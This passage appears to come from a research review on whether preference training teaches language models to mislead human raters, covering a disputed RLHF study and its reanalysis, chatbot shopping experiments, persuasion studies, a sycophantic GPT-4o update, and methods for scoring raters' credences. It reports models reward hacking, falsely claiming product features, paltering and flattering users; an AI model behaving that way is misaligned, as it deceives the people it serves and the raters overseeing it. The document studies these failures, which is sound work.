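In the terms of the signaling game, the sender usually could not observe the state, and the receiver that set the sender's payoff could not check the state either. A sender that nearly always answers B does so in both states, so its choice of option gives the receiver almost no information, and any benefit from training had to come from the argument.

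To see what difference this made, Chandna and colleagues retrained a model with the general reward setup. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy write its reasoning before its answer instead of after it. They then ran the new setup again, this time with the shortened stories and the blind reward model.

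| Run | Model | Story | Accuracy during RLHF | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Llama 2 | Cut; hidden from reward model | About 52% → about 50% | Yes |
| Rerun of the original code | Llama 2 | Cut; hidden from reward model | Fell somewhat | No |
| All changes | Llama 3.1 | Complete for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| Faults restored | Llama 3.1 | Cut; hidden from reward model | Stayed close to chance | No |

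With the complete stories, the reward model's score and true accuracy rose together. The size of the accuracy gain is a little uncertain. According to an appendix, accuracy rose from 36% to 70% over training, but guessing between two options should give 50%, so the starting figure probably includes unfinished answers. These were common early on, also according to the appendix, while the model was learning the required format. Part of the gain may therefore come from finishing more answers.

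The programming setup had milder faults. It cut off the problem description in 30–35% of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why raters found the programs hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model.

### The original team's reply

An earlier version of the reanalysis, posted on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025, included a reply from the original authors. They did not deny that the stories were cut or that the reward model had no access to them, but argued that both conditions occur in practice.

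They replied that several popular reinforcement learning libraries truncate inputs, including the one they had used. Leading AI companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but many other companies may not. They said they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. People with little time cannot check a long article against every answer, so a reward model without the article simulates the supervision a developer would get. They pointed to earlier experiments on QuALITY in which human judges did not have the full text either.

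In their reply, the authors also defended the word "unintended". They had built flawed rewards on purpose to study their effects, but they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception, or rewarded it for fooling people. The flaws were in the reward models, and the people misled were separate raters with weaknesses of their own. The authors considered this separation enough to call the effect on raters unintended, though they accepted that intentionality is a matter of degree.

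The comparison with earlier experiments is weaker than it looks. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in the work that the task-specific reward model drew on had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, so a model could not pass off an invented quotation as genuine. The raters in the new study also had the passage, though little time to use it, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. Wen and colleagues did not mention either condition, which left readers to assume that the model could read the stories it was answering questions about.

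Truncating this severely would also be an odd choice for a developer who wanted correct answers. But a similar situation can arise without faulty code, when a developer trains a model on questions that are too hard for the model to answer and for the reward model to check. Training can then reward plausible wrong answers for much the same reason as it did here. The experiment is better evidence about training on such questions than about RLHF in general.

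### How much of the finding survives

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. False acceptance still rose among the 35 raters who responded to arguments from these particular models, regardless of how those models became persuasive. The reanalysis weakens the inference from those models to ordinary preference training.

It badly weakens that inference for question answering. When the model could read the story, RLHF made it much more accurate, so raters would accept wrong answers on fewer questions even if the remaining mistakes were just as convincing. Suppose raters accepted 70% of wrong answers, as they did in the original study after training with the general reward. If the share of answers that were wrong fell from half to 28%, the share of questions on which raters accepted a wrong answer would fall from about 35% to about 20%.

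But the false-acceptance rate could also have risen in the corrected run. It depends only on the wrong answers, and a model can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more convincing, so higher accuracy is not evidence against a rise. Only human raters could have shown whether the rate rose, and the run had none.

The critics also overstate what their reruns establish. They write that the reward hacking in the original simulation was "entirely due to" the shortened stories and the blind reward model. (Reward hacking means raising the training score without doing what the developers wanted.) Yet when they restored those two faults and kept the newer model and prompts, the reward hacking did not return. Either the older model or the original prompts also contributed, or the result varies from one run to the next. Chandna and colleagues had too little computing power to test which,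 since each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They reply that either explanation would show the original result to be fragile. That is reasonable, but it would not show that the two faults were the entire cause.

Their definition of reward hacking requires the training score to rise while accuracy falls, which makes this rerun harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 points in the original study and stayed near chance in the rerun, so the two outcomes are not very different. A model that remains at chance while its score rises could well be learning to persuade, which is what the original team claimed. The rerun shows that the small drop in accuracy did not recur, but it does not show that the newer model would have left raters unharmed.

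The programming result has held up better in the dispute. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, the reward depended on whether the program passed two tests, and that reward explains fairly directly how raters were misled. However, the result rests on ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. The reward was also a rule that the researchers wrote to imitate raters, and it included no human preferences. The result is good evidence that training against a weak check can produce programs that pass people's equally weak checks, but it is less direct evidence about reward models that learn from preferences.

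### Other studies with people

The original study was useful because it compared the same model before and after preference training, used human judges, and tested answers with a known truth value. No other study from 2025 or 2026 described here does all three, though several do two.

The closest study is a shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A chatbot advises a customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot sees a table of each product's features, with some entries blank, and the customer can learn about the features only by asking. This design avoids the main fault in the QuALITY experiment because the sender, here the chatbot, usually has the information it needs. *RLHS* trained one version of Llama 3 on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had learned how the purchase turned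 out, a method called hindsight simulation. A larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings during training.

Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two chatbots. Immediate satisfaction was nearly identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other, but customers of the first chatbot made worse purchases. Purchases were scored −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Customers of the first chatbot averaged −0.16 and those of the second 0.43. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would keep or return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. Once customers of the first chatbot learned what they had bought, their average rating fell to 2.65.

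This experiment measured people's errors as bad purchases, and it is some of the best evidence that feedback given too early can reward misleading advice. The human results show that training on immediate ratings is worse than training on hindsight ratings. They don't show whether it made the model worse, because nobody shopped with the model as it was before either kind of training. In simulations with an artificial customer, satisfaction rose and the value of purchases fell as training on immediate ratings continued, which suggests that the training caused harm.

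*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, supplies the missing comparison, but only for the sender. It measures what the model claimed about products before and after training on immediate ratings. In 1,200 scenarios each, the product had the feature that the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table. When the feature was absent, the model claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the table had no entry, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

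The model also made the claim slightly more often when it was true, in 97.8% of cases, up from 87.5%. With the three conditions equally common, the share of positive claims that the table supported fell from 73% to 39%. Since a third of the products had the feature anyway, a customer who knew these frequencies would learn very little from hearing the claim. The study used a language model to classify the claims and did not measure whether human customers believed them. Human participants only checked the classifications of misleading language.

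Persuasion experiments have far more participants, but usually concern opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models. In one method, the language model produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model selected the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points for open models, but by only 0.63 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

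Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that methods that made models more persuasive systematically made their claims less accurate. This fits the worry about RLHF, but the reward in the study was persuasion itself, whereas in RLHF persuasion is at most a way of gaining approval. The study also measured agreement with political statements, not whether participants believed the inaccurate claims, so it contains no false-acceptance rate.

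*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which preference training had no statistically significant added effect. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage of preference optimization, which trained the model to favor the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03.

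This is nearly the reverse of what Hackenburg's team found, since their reward model worked and their fine-tuning on persuasive conversations did not. The two studies differ in so many ways that the conflict is hard to interpret. Dalmiere and colleagues took their preference pairs from the dataset they had already used for fine-tuning, so the last stage may have added little new information. They also caution that the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two models are equally persuasive. Most of the issues had no agreed right answer, and the study did not measure errors.

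*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested persuasion on questions with right answers. People took an online quiz for a reward while either a human or a language model tried to talk them into a particular answer. Their accuracy rose when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, argued for the right answer and fell when it argued for the wrong one. The model was more persuasive in both directions than human persuaders who were paid to succeed. The study confirms that a model told to argue for a wrong answer can cause receivers to make errors. But the experimenters assigned the model's answers and did not compare it with the model before preference training, so the study doesn't settle the dispute over whether RLHF leads a model to mislead people without being told to.

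### Evidence from products in use

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback can create incentives to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems, but they attribute it to training on feedback from users, which they regard as importantly different from feedback from annotators hired to judge answers. A developer can give annotators instructions and time to check facts, while a user may click a thumbs-up button simply because the answer is pleasing.

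The best-known case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had limited this behavior. OpenAI also made other changes at the same time, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

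OpenAI's withdrawal of the update shows that a reward based on users' approval can push a widely used model in a direction its developer did not want, but it is limited evidence about false acceptance. OpenAI did not report how many wrong answers users accepted before and after the update, so there are no figures to compare with the 41.0% and 65.1% from the QuALITY experiment. Flattery can also please users without changing their factual beliefs.

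## Choosing the states of the world for a model's answer

To decide whether an answer misled a rater, researchers need a list of the ways the world could be, whereas to calculate a false-acceptance rate they only have to sort answers into right and wrong. The states on the list, which philosophers call a partition, must cover every possibility without overlapping. Researchers have to choose the partition themselves, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer and rater.

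### When the answer creates the state

In a Lewis game, the state exists before the signal. As Fallis and Lewis note, the sender knows the true state but does not choose it. "This answer is correct" is a different sort of state, because it depends on the answer the model gives. A model that picks option A instead of option B may change the state from "incorrect" to "correct".

One repair is to use the possible true answers to the question as the states. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the state is which of the two options is right. Three to five people, working without a time limit, determined the right option for each question before any model answered it. The other repair is to accept states that describe the model's output. The programming task needs this repair because too many different programs can solve the same problem to list them all. Its states are "passes all the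 tests" and "fails at least one".

The choice of states affects the prior. If the states are possible answers, the prior is the rater's credence in each answer before hearing from the model, but if they describe the output, it is how far the rater trusts the model. Suppose option A is right, and a rater with no opinion gives each option a credence of 0.5 but expects the model to be right 80% of the time. The model answers B, so the rater's credence in B rises to 0.8. The model's argument for B then turns out to be rather weak, and the credence drops to 0.7. The table shows the rater's credence in the true state under each repair.

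| True state | Before the answer | After the bare answer | After the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Option A is right" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "The model's answer is wrong" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Over the whole exchange, the model misled the rater about which option was right, but the rater became more accurate about whether the model was right. Using the possible answers as the states captures both the effect of the model's argument and the damage from misplaced trust in the model, while using whether the model's answer is right captures only the effect of the argument.

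The repairs also differ when researchers compare two models. The right option is the same whichever model answers. But if one model writes a working program and the other writes a faulty one for the same problem, the true state differs between the two conditions, and the raters' credences are about different facts. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the problems that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did for false acceptance.

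When a model's answer is a program, the program and the problem together determine whether the program is correct. A receiver who could work out every consequence of what they read would always know the state, so no program could mislead them. A faulty program can mislead raters only because they can't work all this out in ten minutes. Researchers therefore need the credences that real raters reach, since perfect reasoning would give only 0 or 1.

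### How merging states can reverse a verdict

Suppose a model's answer contains a minor error. Before reading the model's argument, a rater has credences of 0.2 that the answer is fully correct, 0.2 that it has a minor error and 0.6 that it is badly wrong. Afterward, these credences are 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. The credence in the true state has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, so the argument informed the rater. If the researcher merges the last two states into "has an error", the credence in the true state falls from 0.8 to 0.45, so the same argument counts as misleading.

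| Partition | True state | Credence in it | Change in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct / minor error / badly wrong | Minor error | 0.2 → 0.3 | +0.58 bits |
| Fully correct / has an error | Has an error | 0.8 → 0.45 | −0.83 bits |
| At most a minor error / badly wrong | At most a minor error | 0.4 → 0.85 | +1.09 bits |

The Brier and log scores agree in every row, so changing the measure of accuracy would not remove the conflict. The argument rightly made the rater less worried about a bad error, but it also made the rater too confident that there was no error. Which effect matters more depends on what the answer is for. A minor error is acceptable for a student who wants the gist of a topic but not for a nurse calculating a dose.

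Researchers can check whether merging states could reverse a verdict by looking at how the signal changed the probability of each false state on the original list. After any merger, the credence in the state that contains the truth is 1 minus the credence in all the other states. If every false state became more probable, that credence falls and the signal is misleading however the states are merged. If every false state became less probable, the signal is informative however they are merged. If some rose and others fell, as in the example, at least one merger makes the signal misleading and at least one makes it informative. The check does not cover splitting states, which can also change the verdict.

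The partition can also set the prior without anybody noticing. Fallis and Lewis make all states equally likely in their examples for simplicity. An experimenter who does the same gives "has an error" a prior of 1/2 on the list with two states, but 2/3 on the list that splits errors into two kinds. If a rater's final credence that a faulty answer has an error is 0.6, it has risen from the first prior but fallen from the second.

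The shopping data from Liang and colleagues contain a small reversal of this kind. Their three states were that the product had the feature, that it lacked it, and that the chatbot's table left the entry blank. If the three states are equally common, the rates measured after training imply that a claim that the feature is present raises the probability of a blank entry from 0.333 to 0.338. The claim is therefore very slightly informative when the entry is blank. If "blank" and "lacks it" are merged into "the table does not support the claim", the same claim lowers the probability of the true state from 0.667 to 0.609, so it misleads. The rise of 0.005 is too small to matter in practice, which is a good reason to report the size of a change as well as its direction.

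Whether a statement is a lie can depend on the list of states. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) gives the example of an exam with possible scores from 0 to 50, where reporting a score of 51 is a lie by his definition only if 51 is among the states. Sobel also distinguishes a true message, which describes a set of states that includes the actual one, from the whole truth, which identifies the actual state alone. "This answer contains an error" is the whole truth if the states are "fully correct" and "has an error", but it is true without being the whole truth if the list separates minor errors from serious ones. A list that records only which option is right cannot represent the invented quotations that some models used to support their answers.

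### Splitting an answer into claims

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with two options or a set of tests. The usual way to check a long answer is to split it into short claims and check each one. VeriScore, for example, uses a language model to extract the checkable claims, compares each with ten web search results, and reports the share that the results support. In signaling terms, each claim gets its own partition with two states, true and false.

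Several claims can be true together, so a list of claims is not itself a partition. Lewis and Fallis (2016) point out in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* that the simple log score applies only where exactly one item on the list is true. A researcher could treat every combination of true and false claims as a state, but an answer with 27 claims would then have more than 100 million states. It is more practical to score each claim separately and add up the scores. The total then depends on how the software splits the answer into claims, since a fact split into two claims counts twice.

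The size of the claims also affects the score. The sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904" has the year wrong by one, so it scores zero as a single claim but 50% when split into a claim about the prize and a claim about the year. According to *TriQua* (2026), larger claims let one wrong detail cancel a correct assertion, while smaller ones lose context that a checker often needs. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that the splitting software may also alter a claim, so that the checker verifies something the model never said.

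Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured how much such details matter. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same set of answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points and changed the ranking of the models. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. They agreed on 78%, and both thought that 24 were not claims at all.

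These errors are large compared with the effects researchers want to detect. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training models to be more factual, and changing the source of evidence moved the scores more than changing the method did. A study of misleading answers would have the same problem if it compared models using claims from separate runs of the software. Researchers could at least extract the claims once, have people correct the list, and ask every rater about the same claims.

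Claim splitting also rewards padding. True claims that did not address the request appeared in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies from each model that wrote at length. Leaving them out lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for more varied requests. The real drop is probably smaller, because the filter used to remove these claims also removed many relevant ones. A model can also score well with answers that contain almost no claims. The model with the highest share of supported claims in its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer.

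### True but selective answers

An answer can mislead people even if every claim in it is true and relevant. Liang and colleagues call this paltering. In their example, an assistant says "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" but omits the high risks, which a claim checker would miss because the sentence itself is true.

*Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* gives a numerical example of what happens to the reader. It uses abstract propositions, but they fit the fund well. Suppose the fund has had strong returns, is risky and charges high fees. A reader has a credence of 0.8 that it has had weak returns, is risky and charges high fees, and 0.19 that it has had strong returns, is safe and charges low fees. Most of the remainder is spread over the other combinations with strong returns. A model then truthfully reports the strong returns. This rules out the combination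 the reader thought most likely, and nearly all of its credence moves to the combination in which the fund is safe and charges low fees. The reader's credence that the fund is risky falls from 0.806 to 0.03, and so does the credence that its fees are high.

Yet the reader's credence in the exact truth (strong returns, risky, high fees) rises from 0.003 to 0.016. If the states are the eight combinations of the three facts, the log score improves by about 2.4 bits, so by this measure the answer informed the reader. But when risk or fees are scored separately, each log score falls by about 4.7 bits. The paper calls the change a bad trade and uses it against the principle that ruling out a false state always improves accuracy. "Bad trade" seems right for an investor, who needs to know about the risk and the fees and gains little from a 1.6% credence in the full truth.

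The Brier score over the eight combinations does worsen in this case, as it should. But it would worsen by the same amount if the fund were risky and cheap, even though the reader would then have become more accurate about fees, because it treats the combinations as unrelated labels. The paper's weighted scores are meant to fix this, although the philosopher Graham Oddie has argued that no score in a very wide class can reward closeness to the truth. A researcher can avoid much of the dispute by asking about risk and fees separately.

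Fallis and Lewis would not call the omission deceptive if the model's sentence had left the reader's view of the risk unchanged. They would say that it kept the reader in the dark. Sobel's broader definition compares the message with others that the sender could have sent, so a partial truth can count as deceptive when the sender could have revealed everything. A literally true message can be deceptive under either definition. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, point out that a true statement can mislead a receiver who expects exaggeration and so discounts the statement.

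Selective answers, known as paltering, became more common and more harmful in the shopping scenarios after preference training. Paltering was associated with a drop in the payoff from the customer's decision of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, controlling for three other kinds of misleading language. However, people barely agreed on which answers contained these kinds of language. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although a language-model judge matched the majority's label 70–90% of the time. Asking people what they believe about the omitted facts after reading an answer would avoid the need for such labels.

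True statements can also mislead through their order. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a language model break summaries of books and television episodes into events and retell them in a different order. In the original version of their example, Mike's violence comes before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John. The reordered version makes the outing look like the cause of the violence.

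FActScore, which checks claims one at a time, scored the faithful text above the reordered one about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The best evaluator, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, did so 64% of the time. Current models would probably do better, but checking claims one at a time would still miss the order of events because no single claim contains it. The order therefore needs its own partition. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that verifies the order separately, and it beat the other claim-level methods by more than 8%.

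### Meaning groups, grades and records of the work

For questions with short open answers, researchers can collect many answers, group those with the same meaning, and treat each group as a state. "Paris" and "It was Paris" would go together. The groups do not always form a partition. If somebody was born in Paris, "Paris" and "France" are both true answers to "Where was this person born?", so the two groups overlap. The true answer may also be missing from the collection, particularly if all the samples came from a model that hasn't learned it. And if researchers group each model's answers separately, they compare the models on different partitions.

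The evidence on how well grouping works in training is only indirect. FAITH, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, samples several answers to a question and uses the spread of their meanings to help estimate whether the model knows the answer. In their reproduction, gains appeared on two of four datasets and averaged about a quarter of the published size. They left out one component of the method, so the grouping may not be the reason the gains were smaller.

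A graded rubric uses levels of quality as the states, rather than just correct and incorrect. With only two states, accepting a program that fails one test counts as the same mistake as accepting one that fails most of them. Wen and colleagues asked raters only whether an output was correct, and they list this as a limitation.

But each extra level adds a boundary for raters to disagree about. Amatya and colleagues used only three grades for short answers (correct, incorrect and not attempted), and replacing one language-model judge with another still changed up to a third of the grades on one benchmark. A grade also doesn't identify the error, so two raters could both choose "minor error" while thinking of different errors, and one of them might have missed the real one.

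Other states describe how the model did the work, such as whether it ran the tests or read the source it cites. These matter more as models carry out longer tasks and report on them. They fit the signaling game fairly well, because the work is over before the model writes its report. Sobel's model allows for such states, since his sender can both send a message and take an action that the receiver does not see. If software has recorded the model's actions, researchers can look up the true state.

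The blank entries in the shopping study are similar, because they describe the information the chatbot had, not the product itself. The researchers controlled the table, so they knew this state for certain. When the model claimed that a product had an unlisted feature, it misrepresented its evidence even if the claim happened to be true. Conversely, a model may truthfully report that it ran the tests when the tests were too weak to find the fault, so states about the work can't replace states about the result.

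### When the right answer is disputed or unknown

A researcher has to know the truth to tell whether a rater moved away from it. For some questions, the best substitute is the judgment of a panel with more time or expertise than the rater. The state is then what the panel would say, which researchers can look up. But if the panel is mistaken, an answer that persuades a rater to disagree with it will count as misleading.

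If the panel is divided, researchers can account for its uncertainty in the score. Suppose the panel's judgments support a probability of 0.8 that option A is right, and a model's argument lowers a rater's credence in A from 0.6 to 0.4. The log score falls by 0.58 bits if A is right and rises by 0.58 bits if B is right, so the expected change is 0.8 × (−0.58) + 0.2 × 0.58, or about −0.35 bits. With an evenly divided panel, the expected change would be zero. This method reflects the panel's uncertainty better than treating the majority's choice as certain, but it only works if the panel's division is a reasonable guide to the probability.

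Automatic checkers can give true claims the same label as false ones. VeriScore does this when its search finds no support for a claim. Where the two human labelers agreed, its labels were correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Suppose raters accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If 35% of the claims labeled false are true, the measured false-acceptance rate will be 0.65 × 30% + 0.35 × 90%, or 51%, instead of 30%. Training that led a model to make more true but obscure claims could raise this rate without misleading anyone. Researchers therefore need a separate label for claims that the evidence does not settle, and should leave those claims out of the false-acceptance rate.

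When nobody knows the answer, the state can be what the evidence supports. For a historical question with balanced evidence, the states might be "the evidence favors A", "the evidence favors B" and "the evidence is balanced". A confident argument for A would then mislead a rater if it convinced them that the evidence favored A, even if A turned out to be true. Experts still have to agree on the state of the evidence, which is often easier than agreeing on the answer.

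### Rules for choosing

Researchers should write down the partition before they collect any credences and use the same one for every model they compare. Otherwise they can pick the partition that gives the result they expected, perhaps without realizing it.

The receiver's decision is the best guide to how finely to divide the states. Two states should be listed separately if the receiver would want to act differently in them. A rater who can only accept or reject a program may need just two states, but a programmer who could use it, repair it or throw it away needs at least three.

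If a question has a short list of possible answers, those answers make better states than "right" and "wrong", because they exist before the model says anything. Otherwise, researchers have to use states that describe the output. If the answer can be separated from the argument for it, they can then fix the state by showing raters the answer alone first and treating only the argument as the signal.

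The list of states should come from the question, not from the model's answer. For a question about an investment, someone who knows what investors need to know would include risk and fees before seeing which facts the model had mentioned. An open question also needs a "none of these" entry, in case the true answer is not listed.

After collecting the credences, researchers can check whether credence in the false states all moved in the same direction. If it did not, they should also report results for the other reasonable partitions for the same decision. Readers can then see whether the answer misled people under every partition or only under the one the researchers chose.

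## Measuring what raters believe

After listing the states, researchers must measure how probable a rater thinks each one is. They can't infer this from approvals and preference clicks, the usual data of preference training. If a rater approves any answer that seems more likely right than wrong, credences of 0.55 and 0.95 produce the same approval. A click on the better of two answers is even less informative, because the rater may think both are wrong and prefer the clearer one.

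To apply the definitions, researchers need the rater's credence in the true state before and after the signal. Suppose a model's answer is wrong, and its argument raises a rater's credence that the answer is right from 0.6 to 0.9. The rater would have accepted the answer anyway, so the verdict stays the same, but the credence in the truth falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a loss of 2 bits. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would change the verdict, but the loss would be less than 0.1 bits.

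*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recorded people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 before and after they heard from AI advisers. Some people with mainstream views were wrong both times, so a count of wrong verdicts would have shown no change for them. But their confidence rose by 20.0% after a single adviser argued one side, compared with 9.9% after a debate between two advisers.

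### What Wen and colleagues recorded

In the reading task, Wen and colleagues let raters choose between "The answer is A" at 100% or 75% confidence, "I'm not sure" at 50%, and "The answer is B" at 75% or 100%. The programming task had a similar scale, from "The code is wrong" to "The code is correct". Acceptance required confidence above 50%, so "I'm not sure" counted as a rejection. The question-answering model rewarded for true correctness generally gave unconvincing arguments that led raters to choose "I'm not sure", so some of its wrong answers counted as rejected when raters were only undecided.

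Nobody asked the raters for a credence before they saw the model's answer. A researcher can still compare two models if both groups of raters started from the same credence. The change in a rater's log score is the final score minus the starting score, so the starting score cancels when the researcher subtracts one model's change from the other's. Final credences can therefore show which model left raters further from the truth, but not whether either model left raters worse off than they were at the start, which is what the definitions depend on.

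An earlier experiment suggests that the missing starting credence may have been near 50%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used two-option questions from the same dataset and asked judges for a credence before they had read any argument. That credence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. If Wen and colleagues' raters also started near 50%, a rater who ended at 75% for the wrong option had lost 1 bit. However, these raters could read the passage, unlike the debate judges, so their own hurried reading may have caused part of the loss.

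The payments in the programming task, which depended on both the verdict and the stated confidence, raise a further problem. In the table, *p* is the rater's credence that their own verdict is right.

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8*p* |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2*p* |
| 50% ("unsure") | $2 | $2 | 2 |

Stating 100% pays more on average than stating 75% when 1 + 8*p* > 2 + 2*p*, or *p* > 1/6, and more than stating "unsure" when *p* > 1/8. Since there are only two verdicts, a rater can always pick one with a credence of at least 1/2. A risk-neutral rater, who cares only about average pay, should therefore always state 100%. At a credence of 0.75, this earns $7 on average, compared with $3.50 for honestly stating 75%. Even a moderately cautious rater who values each payment by its logarithm, so that going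 from $1 to $2 is worth as much as going from $4 to $8, should state 100% whenever *p* is above 0.46.

In the reading task, raters' pay depended only on whether their verdict was correct, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to report it carefully.

Wen and colleagues say they wanted to discourage raters from choosing 50%, and they warn that the confidence labels should be "interpreted with caution and not treated as true probabilities". They still report that after RLHF, raters in the reading task labeled more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75%. The team suggests that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call a program free of bugs.

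The payments do not predict those 75% labels, but Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* makes them less puzzling. It tested a payment rule that also rewards exaggeration. Participants saw a jar in which 12 of 20 marbles were red and stated the probability of drawing a red one. Answering 60% gave them a 52% chance of an $8 prize, and answering 100% gave them a 60% chance. Of those working alone, 89.8% answered 60% anyway. Exaggerating would have gained them only about 64 cents, compared with $3.50 in the programming task. Even so, many of the 75% labels probably expressed real doubt, since they cost the rater money. The 100% labels on programs are harder to interpret, because they could reflect either certainty or the payments.

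### Rules that reward an honest credence

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real credence gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. With two states it is enough to look at one squared gap. Suppose a rater's real credence that an answer is right is *p*, and the rater states *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the rater expects a penalty of

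*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on what the rater states. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the smallest expected penalty. In practice, a weakness of the rule is that it barely penalizes small distortions, since a statement that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty.

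The log score is also strictly proper, as Michael and colleagues prove in an appendix. But a rater who states 0% for something true, or 100% for something false, receives a score of minus infinity. One such rater makes the group's average minus infinity too, and no experimenter can pay out that score. The five-point scale encourages such answers, so anyone computing an average log score from Wen and colleagues' labels must first replace the 0% and 100% labels with less extreme numbers.

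A five-point scale can still work with the Brier score. Healy (2026) shows in his lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods*, that when people must choose from evenly spaced values, rules based on the Brier score are the only proper ones under which the best choice is always the value closest to their real credence. If the top and bottom payments for programs stayed at $9 and $1, such a rule would pay $8.50 for a correct verdict at 75%, $4.50 for a wrong one, and $7 for "unsure". A risk-neutral rater would then state 100% only if their credence was above 87.5%, and choose "unsure" only if it was below 62.5%.

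This version would be expensive, and it would pay $7 to a rater who never looked at the program. If no payment can be negative, this kind of Brier rule always gives a rater who states 50% at least three-quarters of the top payment. Wen and colleagues had reason to worry about that. A separate bonus for a correct verdict would reward effort without encouraging exaggeration, because the rater's honest credence also indicates which verdict is more likely to be right.

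### Do people answer honestly under such rules?

The proof assumes that people want to maximize their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer to report a number closer to 50%, which makes the payments for the two outcomes more alike. The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui introduced in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoids this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. A person who wants the best chance of the prize should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. Hossain and Okui found that this rule produced more accurate reports than the ordinary Brier rule, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed this using a separate group of people for each rule.

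People may misreport their beliefs even under a scoring rule that improves on the Brier rule. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to state that probability. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. When the screen showed the chances of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of reports differed from the probability the students had just been given. The share was 32.5% when students had a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning, and 21.7% when the researchers told them only that honesty would maximize that chance.

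The false reports under full information tended toward 50%. When the probability of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance from 84% to 83%, but it can look better because the gain if the urn is blue is 15 points and the loss if it is red is only 5. One student mostly reported 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

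In a study of raters, this bias would hide some of the harm. Suppose a misleading argument lowers a rater's credence in the truth from 0.5 to 0.1, but the rater reports 0.2. The measured loss is 1.32 bits, but the real loss is 2.32 bits. The bias can also hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more overconfident than women, and found the gap only when they withheld the figures.

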